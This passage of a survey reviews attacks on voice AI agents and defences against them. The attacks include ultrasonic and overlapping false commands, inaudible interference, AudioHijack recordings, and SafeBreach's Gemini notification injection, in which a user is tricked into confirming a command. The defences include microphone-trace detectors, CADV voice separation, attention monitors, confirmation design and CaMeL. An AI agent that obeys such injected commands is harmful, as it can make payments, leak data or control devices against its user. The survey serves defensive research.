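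The phone tests matter because the ultrasonic results from the main benchmark are hard to interpret. In DolphinAttack, the microphone turns ultrasound into something close to ordinary speech. The cloud models received digital audio, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how they represented the ultrasonic commands in it. Many models' audio formats cannot carry ultrasound. If the files contained the speech as it would emerge from a microphone, the benchmark skipped the microphone's conversion, which is the hardest step, and only mixed a second voice into the recording. The 82% result would then measure how readily the models follow commands from a second voice. The 60% result on the Doubao phone would be the better estimate for an inaudible attack, though only for that phone and set-up.

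### Sound that disrupts without giving a command

An attack can fail to control an agent and still stop it from helping the user. Whispered commands succeeded in 6% of trials, but they reduced the share of users' requests that the agents completed from 76% to 23%. In more than 70% of these trials, the agent carried out neither the user's request nor the attacker's command. The more of the user's speech the false command covered, the fewer requests the agents completed.

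Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, studied interference that disrupts models without containing words or hidden instructions. They added sound below 20 hertz, the conventional lower limit of human hearing, to recordings of speech, music and other sounds. They prepared the interference once, with Qwen2.5-Omni as a reference, and used it unchanged against that model and five others. The table shows the share of correct answers to questions about 100 speech recordings, with random noise of the same energy for comparison.

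| Model | Clean recording | Low-frequency interference | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 75% | 47% | 50% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 72% | 49% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 69% | 53% | 53% |
| StepAudio2 Mini | 66% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT-audio-mini | 64% | 50% | 47% |

The interference also increased speech recognition errors, and it worsened every model's English-to-Chinese translations more than any other kind of noise in the study. The largest drop was in recognising emotions from a voice, where StepAudio2 Mini's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. Random guessing among the eight emotions would get about 12% right.

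On the question-answering tests, the low-frequency interference was not significantly more damaging than random noise. Its advantage for an attacker is that people may not notice it. On a scale from 1 to 7, 112 listeners gave the altered recordings an average audibility of 1.33, close to the 1.17 for clean ones. But they listened through ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which often reproduce such low frequencies poorly, so the ratings don't show what people would notice near a source strong enough for a real attack.

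The researchers simulated what the microphone would receive instead of playing the interference through the air. They gave its strength without a physical unit, so it is hard to judge how powerful a source an attacker would need. Other experiments have shown that phone microphones can register frequencies this low, though many devices weaken or filter them. An ordinary phone or laptop loudspeaker might not produce enough sound. The study therefore demonstrates a weakness in the models but does not show whether anyone could exploit it in a home.

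For an agent, a lost word can matter as much as an added one. If a user says "don't send Anna the address yet" and the agent misses "don't" and "yet", it receives the opposite instruction even though no one added a false command. Interference could also hide a correction, or the word "stop" during a task. Distorted names and numbers would have the same effects as accidental mishearings.

An agent could ask the user to repeat an unclear request, but only if it detects its own uncertainty. In the emotion test, Zhang and colleagues found that interference reduced the probability a model assigned to the correct answer from 82% to 2%, while the probability it assigned to the answer it gave fell only from 82% to 78%. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low would probably not have asked.

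There is little evidence on what these errors lead to once an agent has started to act. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of testing methods, describes earlier work in which misheard details ended up in tool calls, but says researchers still need to measure how often this happens with human speakers. Neither of the two tool-using studies it compares on this point interrupted a pending tool call. It is therefore unclear how often a user's late "stop" would cancel the action, or whether the agent would report the outcome correctly.

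### Newer live models

Several companies have released newer voice models than those in *Piggybacking on Perception*, but no published study appears to have repeated its overlapping attacks on them. The closest evidence comes from *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, October 2026), which tested models that listen and speak at the same time. One part checked whether a model stayed silent when it picked up background speech or remarks meant for someone else. If the model stayed silent, GPT-5.4 judged whether its later reply also left out what it should have ignored. The last column combines the two steps.

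| Model | Stayed silent | Then kept the speech out of its reply | Passed both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | 99% | 75% | 74% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 94% | 74% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 69% | 80% | 55% |

Grok Voice and GPT-Realtime-2.1 nearly always stayed silent, as the first column shows, but they then failed the second step in about a quarter of those cases. An overlapping attack could exploit this, because a false command can work without an immediate answer if it influences what the agent does for the user afterwards.

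These figures are not attack success rates, because the background speech in *DuplexAct* was harmless and the test didn't measure tool calls. They also don't cover ultrasound, which the test's audio format could not carry. A deliberate attacker would probably succeed more often than a bystander would by accident, although a product might block the resulting tool call.

Developers' own safety scores may not cover whether the software around a voice model enforces authorisation. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), Alibaba's technical report on its live voice model, gives the model a 92% pass rate on the safety of whole conversations, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, but states that its safety benchmarks do not measure this enforcement.

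*Render Before Reading* (2026) tested keeping the trusted instructions as text while converting the untrusted material, which contained malicious instructions, into speech. Compared with supplying everything as text, this reduced attack success from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5 Omni Plus. The models seem to give spoken material less authority when the real instructions arrive in writing. The result depends on a separation that live voice conversation lacks, since the user's request and the attacker's command both arrive as speech.

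## Detecting false commands in the sound and in the model

When a user's request and an attacker's command both arrive as speech, a model often follows the wrong one. A separate detector can use evidence that the model does not use, though each kind of evidence reveals only some attacks. An ultrasonic command leaves traces as it passes through a microphone, an altered recording may stop working after a small change to the sound, and a hijacked model's attention to the recording may be unusual.

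### Traces of ultrasound at the microphone

Most microphone circuits already filter out ultrasound, but only after the microphone has turned the command into ordinary speech. A manufacturer would have to block the ultrasound earlier or add a second microphone that can register it. Roy and colleagues consider the problem fairly easy to solve with a second microphone, but this would not help people who already own a device. Another proposal is to cancel the ultrasound by transmitting an inverted copy of it. In *EarArray*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) object that this also needs extra equipment, which would have to emit ultrasound constantly and might harm people's health or disturb their pets.

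Roy and colleagues wanted a defence that manufacturers could add through software, so they looked for traces of the attack in an ordinary recording. If *v* is the waveform of a spoken command, a normal recording contains *v* and some noise. After an ultrasonic attack, the recording contains noise and a scaled version of

1 + 2*v* + *v*²

The constant 1 carries no sound, and 2*v* is the command that the recogniser transcribes. The squared term is much weaker, but a person speaking normally would not produce it. It leaves three clues:

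- **Very low frequencies.** Squaring a voice creates energy below 50 hertz, where human speech has almost none.
- **A matching rhythm.** This low-frequency energy rises and falls with the strength of the voice.
- **A lopsided waveform.** A squared number is never negative, so the waveform's peaks reach further in one direction than in the other.

Low-frequency energy is a poor test by itself, because fans, air conditioners and wind also produce it. The rhythm is better evidence, since fan noise does not follow the speaker's voice. An attacker can add noise to hide the rhythm, but this adds energy to a range that should be almost silent. The detector in Roy and colleagues' LipRead system therefore combines all three clues.

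The researchers tested the detector on five hours of human commands and seven hours of ultrasonic ones, including some whose traces they had tried to hide. Of its alarms, 97% were for real attacks (precision), and it caught 98% of the attacks (recall). The researchers also played 130 household noises during some tests. The detector still caught nearly every attack, but it raised slightly more false alarms when the noise was much louder than the speech.

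Whether the method works on every device is less certain. Roy and colleagues say the detector does not need separate training for each device, but they made their recordings with Samsung S6 phones and standalone microphone chips. Zhang and colleagues later found the lopsided waveform on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4S or an iPhone SE. They also cite work showing an attacker can conceal all three clues. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove mathematically that their defence would withstand every attack.

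### Comparing several microphones

EarArray avoids these differences between microphones by examining how the sound reaches the device. Sound bends easily around objects smaller than its wavelength. A 500-hertz tone, within the range of speech, has a wavelength of about 70 centimetres and spreads around a smart speaker. Ultrasound has a wavelength of less than two centimetres, so the speaker blocks much of it. Microphones facing the source receive a strong signal, while those on the far side receive very little. Air also absorbs ultrasound faster than speech, which adds to the difference.

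Zhang and colleagues built a cylinder with five microphones to represent a smart speaker, and a box with three to represent a phone. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two patterns. It was about 99% accurate with the cylinder, and could usually also identify the attacker's direction. Accuracy hardly changed when they moved the source from 30 centimetres to three metres away, or put the cylinder near a wall. With the box, accuracy stayed above 96.8%.

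The method was weaker when ultrasound came from two sources at once, because this made the levels at the microphones more even. In the worst case, the detector caught 85.7% of the attacks. Roy and colleagues had rejected a similar defence three years earlier, after finding that two sources could make the differences between microphones look normal. EarArray's results suggest that two sources only partly defeat the defence, at least when it uses five well-placed microphones.

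Commercial devices may have a less suitable microphone arrangement. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that face different directions, but the popular smart speakers they examined had all of theirs on the top surface. The Google Home had only two microphones, and EarArray needs at least three. Phone apps could not record from each microphone separately, so owners could not install the defence themselves. A manufacturer such as Apple or Amazon would have to build it into the assistant.

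EarArray might also help against lasers. Zhang and colleagues expect a laser to affect only one microphone, which would produce an even clearer difference between microphones than ultrasound does. They did not test lasers.

Wang and colleagues' survey describes two newer microphone defences. NormDetect models how the frequencies in harmless audio change over time and can flag recordings that do not fit the pattern. MicGuard checks for traces left by several methods of injecting a signal from outside the normal range of speech. Both defences still depend on the device and the attack, and Wang and colleagues are unsure whether either would detect a new method.

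None of these microphone defences is designed to stop AudioHijack, whose altered recordings use audible frequencies and may reach the agent as an uploaded file. The defences would also let through a command spoken aloud in a language the user does not understand.

### Asking for a second recording

Interference below the range of human hearing needs another kind of check, because it disrupts the user's speech without adding a command. Zhang and colleagues, who demonstrated this interference on audio language models in 2026, also developed a detector for it. The detector measures how a recording's energy is spread across frequencies, ignoring overall loudness, and compares the result with two typical patterns, one for clean recordings and one for recordings with interference.

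If the detector finds interference, the agent asks the user to repeat the request. The model then receives both recordings and an instruction to use only what is clear and consistent between them. With interference, the six models averaged 28.5% accuracy. A clean second recording raised this to 46.1%. The improvement was smaller if the interference continued during the second recording, which an attacker could ensure by leaving the source on.

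The researchers report detection scores, which combine precision and recall, of 90% to 99%. The score was lowest on recordings of emotional speech, where the detector caught all the interference but had a precision of only 81%. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and disrupted recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 23% of the clean ones. A version trained only on people reading aloud had a precision of 59% on the same test, which would mean false alarms for about 69% of clean recordings. A detector trained on calm speech might therefore interrupt a user who is upset or excited.

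A false alarm delays the user and can also affect the answer. When the researchers supplied two recordings for every clean request, most results changed little, but Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at answering questions fell from 75% to 62%. They simulated the microphone's input here too, so the tests do not show how well the defence would work in a real room.

### Changing the sound and comparing the results

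An altered recording often depends on small, precise changes to the waveform. Slightly reducing the sound quality may stop these changes from working while leaving the original speech understandable to people. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses this weakness to detect attacks. It transcribes a recording, transforms the sound, transcribes it again and compares the two transcripts. Harmless speech should produce nearly the same words both times, but the attacker's command may appear only in the first transcript, with quite different words in the second.

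The result depends on the transformation. Some simply round the signal's values more coarsely or remove certain frequencies. Others reduce the sound to a compact description of the features that matter for speech or hearing, then rebuild it from that description. One such description represents how the vocal tract shapes a voice, and another records the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as people perceive them.

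*WaveGuard* also tested an adaptive attacker who knew everything about the defence. That attacker could easily defeat the simple transformations with changes too small for people to hear. The attacker could also defeat the transformations based on speech or hearing, but only with audible changes. Those transformations would therefore help a user who listens to a recording before asking for a summary, but not one whose agent automatically collects audio from websites.

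Comparing transcripts is also unlikely to reveal an ultrasonic command, because once recorded it is close to ordinary speech and should survive the transformation like any other words. The same applies to a foreign-language command played through a loudspeaker. WaveGuard can detect when a recogniser transcribes words that are not really there, but it cannot determine who spoke real words or whether that person had permission.

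WaveGuard is also harder to use with an audio language model, because the model may answer the same request in different words even if nobody has tampered with the recording. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted the method for their AudioHijack attack by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs before and after the transformation.

This worked poorly for all four transformations that Chen and colleagues tried. The detector had less than a 60% chance of giving a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless recording, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that the transformations did not remove the echo-like changes, and that the output probabilities were too unstable to compare reliably. Their test is weak evidence of how well WaveGuard works in its original use, because they had to replace its comparison of transcripts.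 A pipeline with separate speech recognition could still use the original method.

Chen and colleagues had more success when they hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its output probabilities changed. This method had a 71% to 85% chance of ranking an attack as more suspicious than a harmless recording, depending on how much audio they hid. But when they set the detector to miss attacks and wrongly flag harmless recordings at the same rate, that rate was 21% to 36%, which is too high for an agent that people use every day.

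### Cleaning the recording before the model receives it

Another approach, called purification, tries to remove an attack without first deciding whether there is one. Wang and colleagues describe AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model, a model that learns to turn noisy data back into clean data. AudioPure adds some noise to the recording, which can drown out an attacker's delicate changes. The diffusion model then reconstructs a recording that resembles natural sound, and the agent receives this version instead of the original.

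A developer can put a system that cleans recordings in front of an existing audio language model without retraining the model. The developer doesn't need to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, because the system cleans every recording. But the developer may not learn of an attempted attack unless another program compares the original and cleaned recordings.

The reconstruction can also remove sounds that the model needs. A speech recogniser needs only the words, but an audio language model may use a speaker's tone, background noise or music to answer a question. A newer method, TDAP, uses a description of the task to help preserve the relevant sounds. According to Wang and colleagues, most research on purification and similar defences has covered speech recognition or sound classification. It is therefore unclear how well these defences would protect a complete voice agent.

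Ordinary audio compression has proved unreliable as protection, because some attacks still work after it.

### Warning the model and checking its attention

Chen and colleagues tested a prompt that warned Mistral's Voxtral-Mini not to follow commands hidden in audio. The prompt explained the attack and gave one example of a normal response and one of a hijacked response. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the warning reduced AudioHijack's success by less than seven percentage points. It had more effect on recordings meant to make the model refuse a request or present a malicious link.

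The attack mostly succeeded even though the researchers had prepared these recordings for the model without the warning. The warning relies on the model recognising an instruction that came from the recording, but AudioHijack's recordings contain no spoken instruction.

They then prompted the model to compare its own response with the user's original instruction. This self-check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless responses. It was better at detecting obviously malicious behaviour, but almost never detected attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it could not process audio. Those answers look like ordinary failures. The self-check also has to run before the agent acts, because detecting a false command afterwards cannot undo an action such as sending an email.

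Chen and colleagues got much better results by examining the model's attention. As the model produces its answer, their detector measures how much attention goes to the recording and how much to the user's request. It records the difference at many points in the model, then uses a simple classifier to separate normal patterns from suspicious ones.

This method had 98% precision and 93% recall. It worked because AudioHijack's recordings draw attention away from the user's request, which leaves a consistent pattern even if the response looks harmless.

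The detector performed worse against an adaptive attacker who knew about it. Precision fell to 90% and recall to 69%, so it missed nearly a third of the attacks. Adapting the attack to avoid detection lowered its success rate by no more than ten percentage points.

The method also requires access to the model's internal activity. A company that runs its own model can measure this activity, but a developer who uses a commercial model through an online interface usually cannot. That developer would depend on the provider to complete the check before allowing any tool call.

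Live conversation poses another difficulty for AudioHijack's detector, which compares the model's attention to a recording with its attention to a separate user request. When an attacker speaks over the user, both voices are in the same audio, and the detector would first have to identify which parts came from each speaker.

### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues developed a defence called CADV for attacks that overlap with the user's speech. It checks the sound before the agent receives it, in three steps:

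1. **Separate the voices.** A neural network divides the audio into the main voice and a possible second voice. CADV ignores the second one if it is too quiet compared with the first.
2. **Compare the speakers.** Another network turns each voice into a set of numbers that represents its characteristics. CADV measures how similar the two sets are. It adjusts the required similarity for quiet voices, which are harder to identify.
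3. **Check for a command.** Speech recognition transcribes the second voice. CADV looks for enough meaningful words to rule out laughter and short interjections.

CADV blocks the input only if it contains a second voice that is strong enough, seems to belong to someone else, and contains meaningful speech. Users do not have to register their voices. Liu and colleagues chose this design because several people may use the same agent and an attacker may be able to imitate a registered voice.

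The table shows the average attack success rates across the 11 models that Liu and colleagues had tested without a defence.

| Disguise | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Speech carried on ultrasound | 82% | 34% |
| Pulses | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Very high frequencies | 71% | 2% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Noise texture | 49% | 6% |
| Changed speed | 42% | 20% |
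| Scrambled frequencies | 33% | 2% |
| Inverted frequencies | 8% | 1% |
| Whispering | 6% | 1% |

CADV cut the average success rate across the ten disguises from 49% to 14%. It also reduced success more than two prompt-based defences did in a test on Qwen3-Omni-Flash. But an attacker can choose the disguise that works best, so the 34% success rate for ultrasonic commands is a better measure of the remaining danger than the average. Foreign speech is nearly as successful and needs no special equipment.

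The ultrasonic result is also puzzling. Liu and colleagues report that CADV detected more than 80% of several kinds of attack and worked especially well against ultrasonic commands. If it had blocked more than 80% of the ultrasonic commands, fewer than 20% could have succeeded. The researchers may have measured detection and attack success under different conditions, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

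They then tested whether CADV would wrongly flag harmless requests in six kinds of background noise, with 200 requests for each.

| Background | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Public station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14% |
| Office meeting | 35% |

Traffic rarely caused false alarms, but conversation often did. The meeting recordings came from a small room where several people talked at once. CADV could easily mistake these people for attackers because their voices differed from the user's and their speech contained meaningful words. As Liu and colleagues describe it, CADV's final step checks for meaningful speech of a minimum length but not for an instruction to the agent, so talk about lunch could pass that check as easily as a request to send money.

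Someone who made 20 requests during a day of meetings would have about seven wrongly flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm such requests, but acknowledge that this would make the agent less convenient. A better check of the words might reduce false alarms, but it would have to recognise every harmful command an attacker could invent.

CADV can also miss an attack if there is no clear second speaker. Liu and colleagues warn that it is less reliable when an attacker replays the user's own voice or imitates it well, and they leave tests of such attackers to future work. CADV could also miss an attacker who waits until the user has stopped talking, because it would receive only one voice and have no registered sample to compare it with. It probably would not detect AudioHijack either, since that attack does not add a second person's speech.

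### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that does well in tests may still be impractical for a service that processes millions of recordings. Researchers often include a large share of attacks in their tests so that they can measure how many the detector catches. In everyday use, nearly all recordings are probably harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

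AudioHijack's attention detector is a useful example. Suppose that Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless recordings. A recall of 93% would mean that it caught 930 attacks. If those made up 98% of its alarms, there were about 949 alarms in total, including 19 false ones. In general, for a test with equal numbers of both,

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

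0.93 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.9%

If a service received a million clips and 100 of them were attacks, the detector would catch 93 attacks and miss seven. It would also flag 1.9% of the 999,900 harmless clips, which is about 19,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 200 would be for a real attack, although the precision in the test was 98%. The attack rate in this example is invented because there is no reliable figure for real services.

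The 1.9% false-positive rate depends on the ratio of harmless recordings to attacks in the test set, which Chen and colleagues do not give when they describe the detector. If the test set had ten harmless recordings for every attack, the same precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of 0.19%. The service would then have about 1,900 false alarms, still around 20 for each attack it caught.

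The next table applies the same assumed attack frequency to three results from Chen and colleagues. The attention figures also assume a balanced test, while the researchers reported the false-positive rate for self-checking directly.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, original attack | 1.9% | 93 | 19,000 |
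| Attention, adaptive attacker | 7.7% | 69 | 77,000 |
| Self-checking | 4% | 28 | 40,000 |

The increase in false alarms from 1.9% to 7.7% is surprising, because an attacker's choices should not change how a fixed detector treats harmless recordings. If the test was balanced both times, the researchers probably adjusted the detector to the new attack and had to accept more false alarms to catch 69% of the attack recordings. A company that had not seen the new attack could not make that adjustment, so its detector might catch a smaller share.

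Some detectors have much lower reported false-positive rates. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector from the company Emvo that looks for malicious requests in ordinary speech. In a test with 300 malicious and 647 harmless clips, it missed seven malicious clips and wrongly flagged one harmless clip. Its false-positive rate was therefore 0.15%, or about 1,500 false alarms in a million harmless clips.

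But a rate based on one mistake is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.004% to 0.9%, or about 40 to 8,600 false alarms per million. The clips were also studio recordings in English. The harmless clip that the detector flagged had a speaker with a non-native accent and another person talking at the same time, conditions that would be common in real use. The malicious clips mostly contained openly spoken requests, so the result does not show that the detector would catch a hidden attack.

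A company could reduce the number of false alarms by checking only recordings that would lead to a risky action. Suppose 10,000 of the million clips would cause a payment or share private data, and these include all 100 attacks. With a false-positive rate of 1.9%, the attention detector would still catch 93 attacks but raise only about 190 false alarms. About one alarm in three would point to a real attack, so interrupting the user to ask for confirmation would be more reasonable.

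## Limiting what a false command can do

Even a good detector misses some false commands. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should plan for these misses. They note that image recognition still has no general defense against adversarial inputs after more than a decade of research, and they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

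Google (2025) puts more emphasis on making attacks difficult and expensive. It describes layers of protection for Gemini, including training on examples of attacks, classifiers for malicious instructions, and user confirmation. A company can combine both approaches, but if it only makes attacks harder, an attacker who succeeds can use everything the agent is allowed to do.

The rule is harder to apply to voice because trusted and untrusted speech may arrive through the same microphone. The agent first has to decide whose words count as a request.

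### Who spoke, to whom, and with what authority

Wang and colleagues separate three things that an agent needs to know: who spoke, whether that person was addressing the agent, and whether they may order this particular action. They express the resulting security failure as a formula, where *x* is the sound, *c* is the situation and *u* is the requested operation:

(ŝ, d̂) = G(*x*, *c*)

â = P(ŝ, d̂, *u*, *c*)

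a\* = P(s\*, d\*, *u*, *c*)

The agent uses a method, G, to estimate the speaker (ŝ) and the addressee (d̂). The policy, P, returns 1 for permission and 0 for refusal. The agent's decision, â, is the policy's output given these estimates, while a\* is its output given the true speaker and addressee. Security fails when the agent permits something it should have refused (â = 1 and a\* = 0).

An agent that lets only the parents in a household unlock the front door by voice can still be wrong about who is speaking or who is being addressed. It might mistake a visitor for the father and obey him, or correctly recognize the father but obey when he was asking his daughter to unlock the door.

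The formula measures the agent against its policy, however bad the policy is. If the owner lets anyone unlock the door, obeying a burglar's command to unlock it does not count as a failure. Wrongly refusing a parent's command does not count either, although such refusals are the main drawback of most safeguards.

The formula also assumes that the speaker asked for the operation the agent received. In the backdoor attack by Krčo and colleagues, the genuine user is speaking to her own agent and is allowed to transfer money, so both decisions equal 1. The command is still false, because the speech model added the transfer to her words. An agent also needs to know whether the speaker asked for the action, and checking the voice cannot establish this.

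### Recognising the owner's voice

Voice matching compares a speaker's voice with samples from registered users. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* explains how to limit orders to recognised members of the household, a restriction that would probably have prevented the dollhouse orders of 2017. It does not cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, Alexa skills or Amazon Pay, so a stranger's command might still result in charges for those.

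Google presents its equivalent, Voice Match, largely as a way to personalise calendars and music. Its *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* warns that other people who speak to a shared device may be able to use the owner's linked music and video services. GearBrain reported that Google had admitted someone with a recording of the owner's voice could use it to access personal information.

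An attacker can also synthesise the owner's voice or convert another voice to resemble it. Liveness checks try to detect this by looking for physical signs that a person, not a loudspeaker, produced the sound. They could in principle reject an inaudible command even if it imitated the owner perfectly. Wang and colleagues note that checking a voice's authenticity may require enrolment, extra hardware or particular recording conditions. Neither kind of check would stop a visitor whom the policy allows to give orders, or a tampered recording that the owner uploads.

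Both checks can exclude people who depend on voice control. Illness can change a voice, and some conditions make speech vary from day to day. A person who talks through a speech-generating device has a synthetic voice that comes from a loudspeaker, which a liveness check is supposed to reject. That person would need another way to prove who they are.

### Detecting speech meant for the device

An agent can also try to ignore speech not addressed to it. Wang and colleagues describe a training method that teaches audio language models to ignore bystanders, and a small model that separates requests to a voice assistant from side conversations. Android Authority reported that an update to Gemini for Home reduced accidental activations and filtered background speech better.

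Detecting whether speech is meant for the device mainly prevents accidents, such as the agent obeying an order from a television programme. It offers much less protection against a deliberate attacker, whose command really is addressed to the agent, so even a perfect detector would let it through.

A detector that is too strict may also cut off users who pause mid-sentence or whose speech differs from the training recordings. Google added a new version of Continued Conversation to Gemini for Home on 21 April 2026. This helps people who find it tiring to repeat a wake phrase, but it also helps attackers.

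### A spoken "yes" to an unheard question

Spoken confirmation can catch an error that voice matching misses. If the agent asks "Send Hannah the address?", the user can correct the name. The question can also expose a command the user never gave, but only if the user hears it and is the one who answers, since an attacker who can play a hidden command might also play a hidden "yes".

The security company SafeBreach found a way to get the genuine user to approve a false command. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, its researchers put malicious instructions in ordinary messages from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. The instructions entered Gemini's conversation when the user asked it to read the notifications aloud. Gemini's safeguards still required approval for risky actions, so the researchers made what the user heard differ from what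 the safeguard processed.

VPNCentral's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw* describes two ways researchers could get a user to give authorisation unknowingly. In one, Gemini asked for authorisation in a foreign language and then asked a harmless question in English. The user answered "yes" to the English question, and the system could apply that answer to the authorisation. In the other, the researchers put the authorisation text inside a hyperlink, which Gemini's synthetic voice skipped, so the user heard only something harmless.

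SafeBreach showed that an attacker could use text messages to control smart-home devices, start a Zoom video call, write deceptive messages that seemed to come from trusted contacts, or plant false information in the assistant's long-term memory. The danger was greatest when people could not look at the screen, for example while driving. The attack used no hidden sound, but it exploited the fact that users of voice interfaces hear only part of what the system processes.

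SafeBreach told Google about the weakness in August 2025, and Google patched it in mid-November by improving its content classifiers. The details became public in June 2026, when Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) also reported that Google had mitigated the problem. Better classifiers may recognise these tricks but could miss new ones. SafeBreach urged companies to rethink how their assistants handle trust and permissions instead of fixing one attack route at a time.

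Confirmation would probably be more secure if ordinary software, not the language model, wrote the question. The software could build the question from the tool call itself, in the user's language, and accept a "yes" only as an answer to that question. A hidden link in a message could then no longer change what the user was approving.

The wording of a confirmation request does not help if users have stopped listening. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. CADV wrongly flagged about a third of requests made during office meetings, so asking users to confirm every flagged request would get them used to saying yes. Confirmation is more useful if the agent asks for it only before payments, messages to new contacts and other actions that are hard to undo.

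### Confirming with a code or a screen

A PIN makes it harder for an attacker to answer the agent's question. An attacker with three guesses at a random four-digit code has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. But the owner has to say the Alexa purchase code aloud rather than type it, so anyone within earshot can learn it, as How-To Geek points out. Sugawara and colleagues also found in their laser experiments that some services let an attacker keep guessing.

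Sound alone cannot normally unlock a phone or tap a button, so an on-screen confirmation is a stronger barrier if it shows exactly what the agent is about to do. It would help prevent the agent from making an unwanted payment or disclosing a location, including when speech recognition has added words to the user's request.

Locking a phone blocks only some voice commands. According to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, Gemini asks the user to unlock the phone before it reads out personal content such as the calendar. While the phone is locked, Gemini can still create reminders and events and control most smart devices. An attacker who cannot read the calendar might therefore still be able to add a false appointment to it.

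Gemini can also make calls and send texts from a locked phone, but only if the owner has allowed it. To let it read and reply to notifications while the phone is locked, the owner has to turn on three settings, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*: use of Gemini without unlocking, calls and messages without unlocking, and the phone's own setting for sensitive notifications. Turning on all three allows hands-free messaging but removes much of the lock's protection.

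These protections can seriously hinder people who rely on voice because they cannot easily use a touchscreen. When ElPell asked why Gemini would not open a garage door, Google's specialist suggested operating the door manually through the Google Home app or switching the watch back to the older Google Assistant. The app is little use to someone who cannot tap it, and switching assistants removes the protection. A better design would let owners confirm commands with any secure method they can use, such as face recognition or an adapted switch. A blind user might need to hear the details of a command through a screen reader before approving it.

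### Fewer permissions and time to undo mistakes

The simplest way to stop a false command from triggering a payment is to give the agent no means of paying. This works no matter how the attacker delivers the command or how convincing it sounds. Wang and colleagues describe MiniScope, which grants an agent only the permissions that its current task requires, and RoboGuard, which checks a robot's planned actions against formal safety rules before the robot moves. They also note that existing controls on agents' actions rarely take into account who spoke or to whom.

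Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a particularly strict design for customer service. The language model can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending customers a link to their last order or directing them to the page where they change their password. It does not see the results of these actions, so nothing in them can influence its next choice. A false command could still make the model choose the wrong action, but could not make it take one outside the list, such as issuing a refund.

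Such a list makes the agent less flexible, so a caller with an unusual problem would need a human. Permissions also don't prevent misuse of the tools that the agent needs for its job. Li and colleagues removed a bank agent's direct access to customer records and found that callers could still waste its time and gain extra privileges. They recommend limits on repeated requests, monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and a human operator who can take over.

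Delaying actions that an agent must be able to perform gives the owner a chance to intervene. A bank could hold the first payment to a new recipient for a day and notify the customer by phone notification. An online shop could wait an hour before dispatching an order. Wang and colleagues call for clear points at which someone can still stop an unsafe operation, and for ways to reverse it or compensate for it afterwards. They suggest that tests of agents should measure these safeguards as well as how often a model proposes something unsafe.

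A delay does not suit every action. Someone standing outside in the rain needs the door to open immediately, and nobody can retract a secret once the agent has spoken it. A delayed payment can also harm a customer with an urgent bill. The agent could act sooner for people who confirm on another device, but this would again favour those who can operate one.

False memories need a different safeguard because they may influence an action weeks later. Wang and colleagues describe PPMF, a system that records where each memory came from and keeps that record even when the agent condenses its memories. Before a risky action, PPMF checks whether the memories involved have enough authority to justify it. If an attacker's recording had planted a false number for the family plumber, that record could show that the number did not come from the owner. PPMF was not designed for audio, so it would still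 depend on the agent identifying the speaker correctly when it stored the memory.

Wang and colleagues also warn about agents that switch between a remote service and a local model. If the connection fails, the local model may reasonably do less, but it should not skip a confirmation or gain extra permissions. Otherwise an attacker could try to interrupt the connection before giving a false command.

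### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, decides what an agent will do before the agent reads anything from an outsider. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged language model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls. It does not see untrusted material.
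2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. If the program needs information from a document or an email, a quarantined language model extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
4. The software labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the labels and either allows the call or refuses it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The program reads the calendar and sends one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a second email, though it can change the text of the first. The labels are meant to address this remaining danger by letting a policy refuse, for instance, an email that would send private information to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

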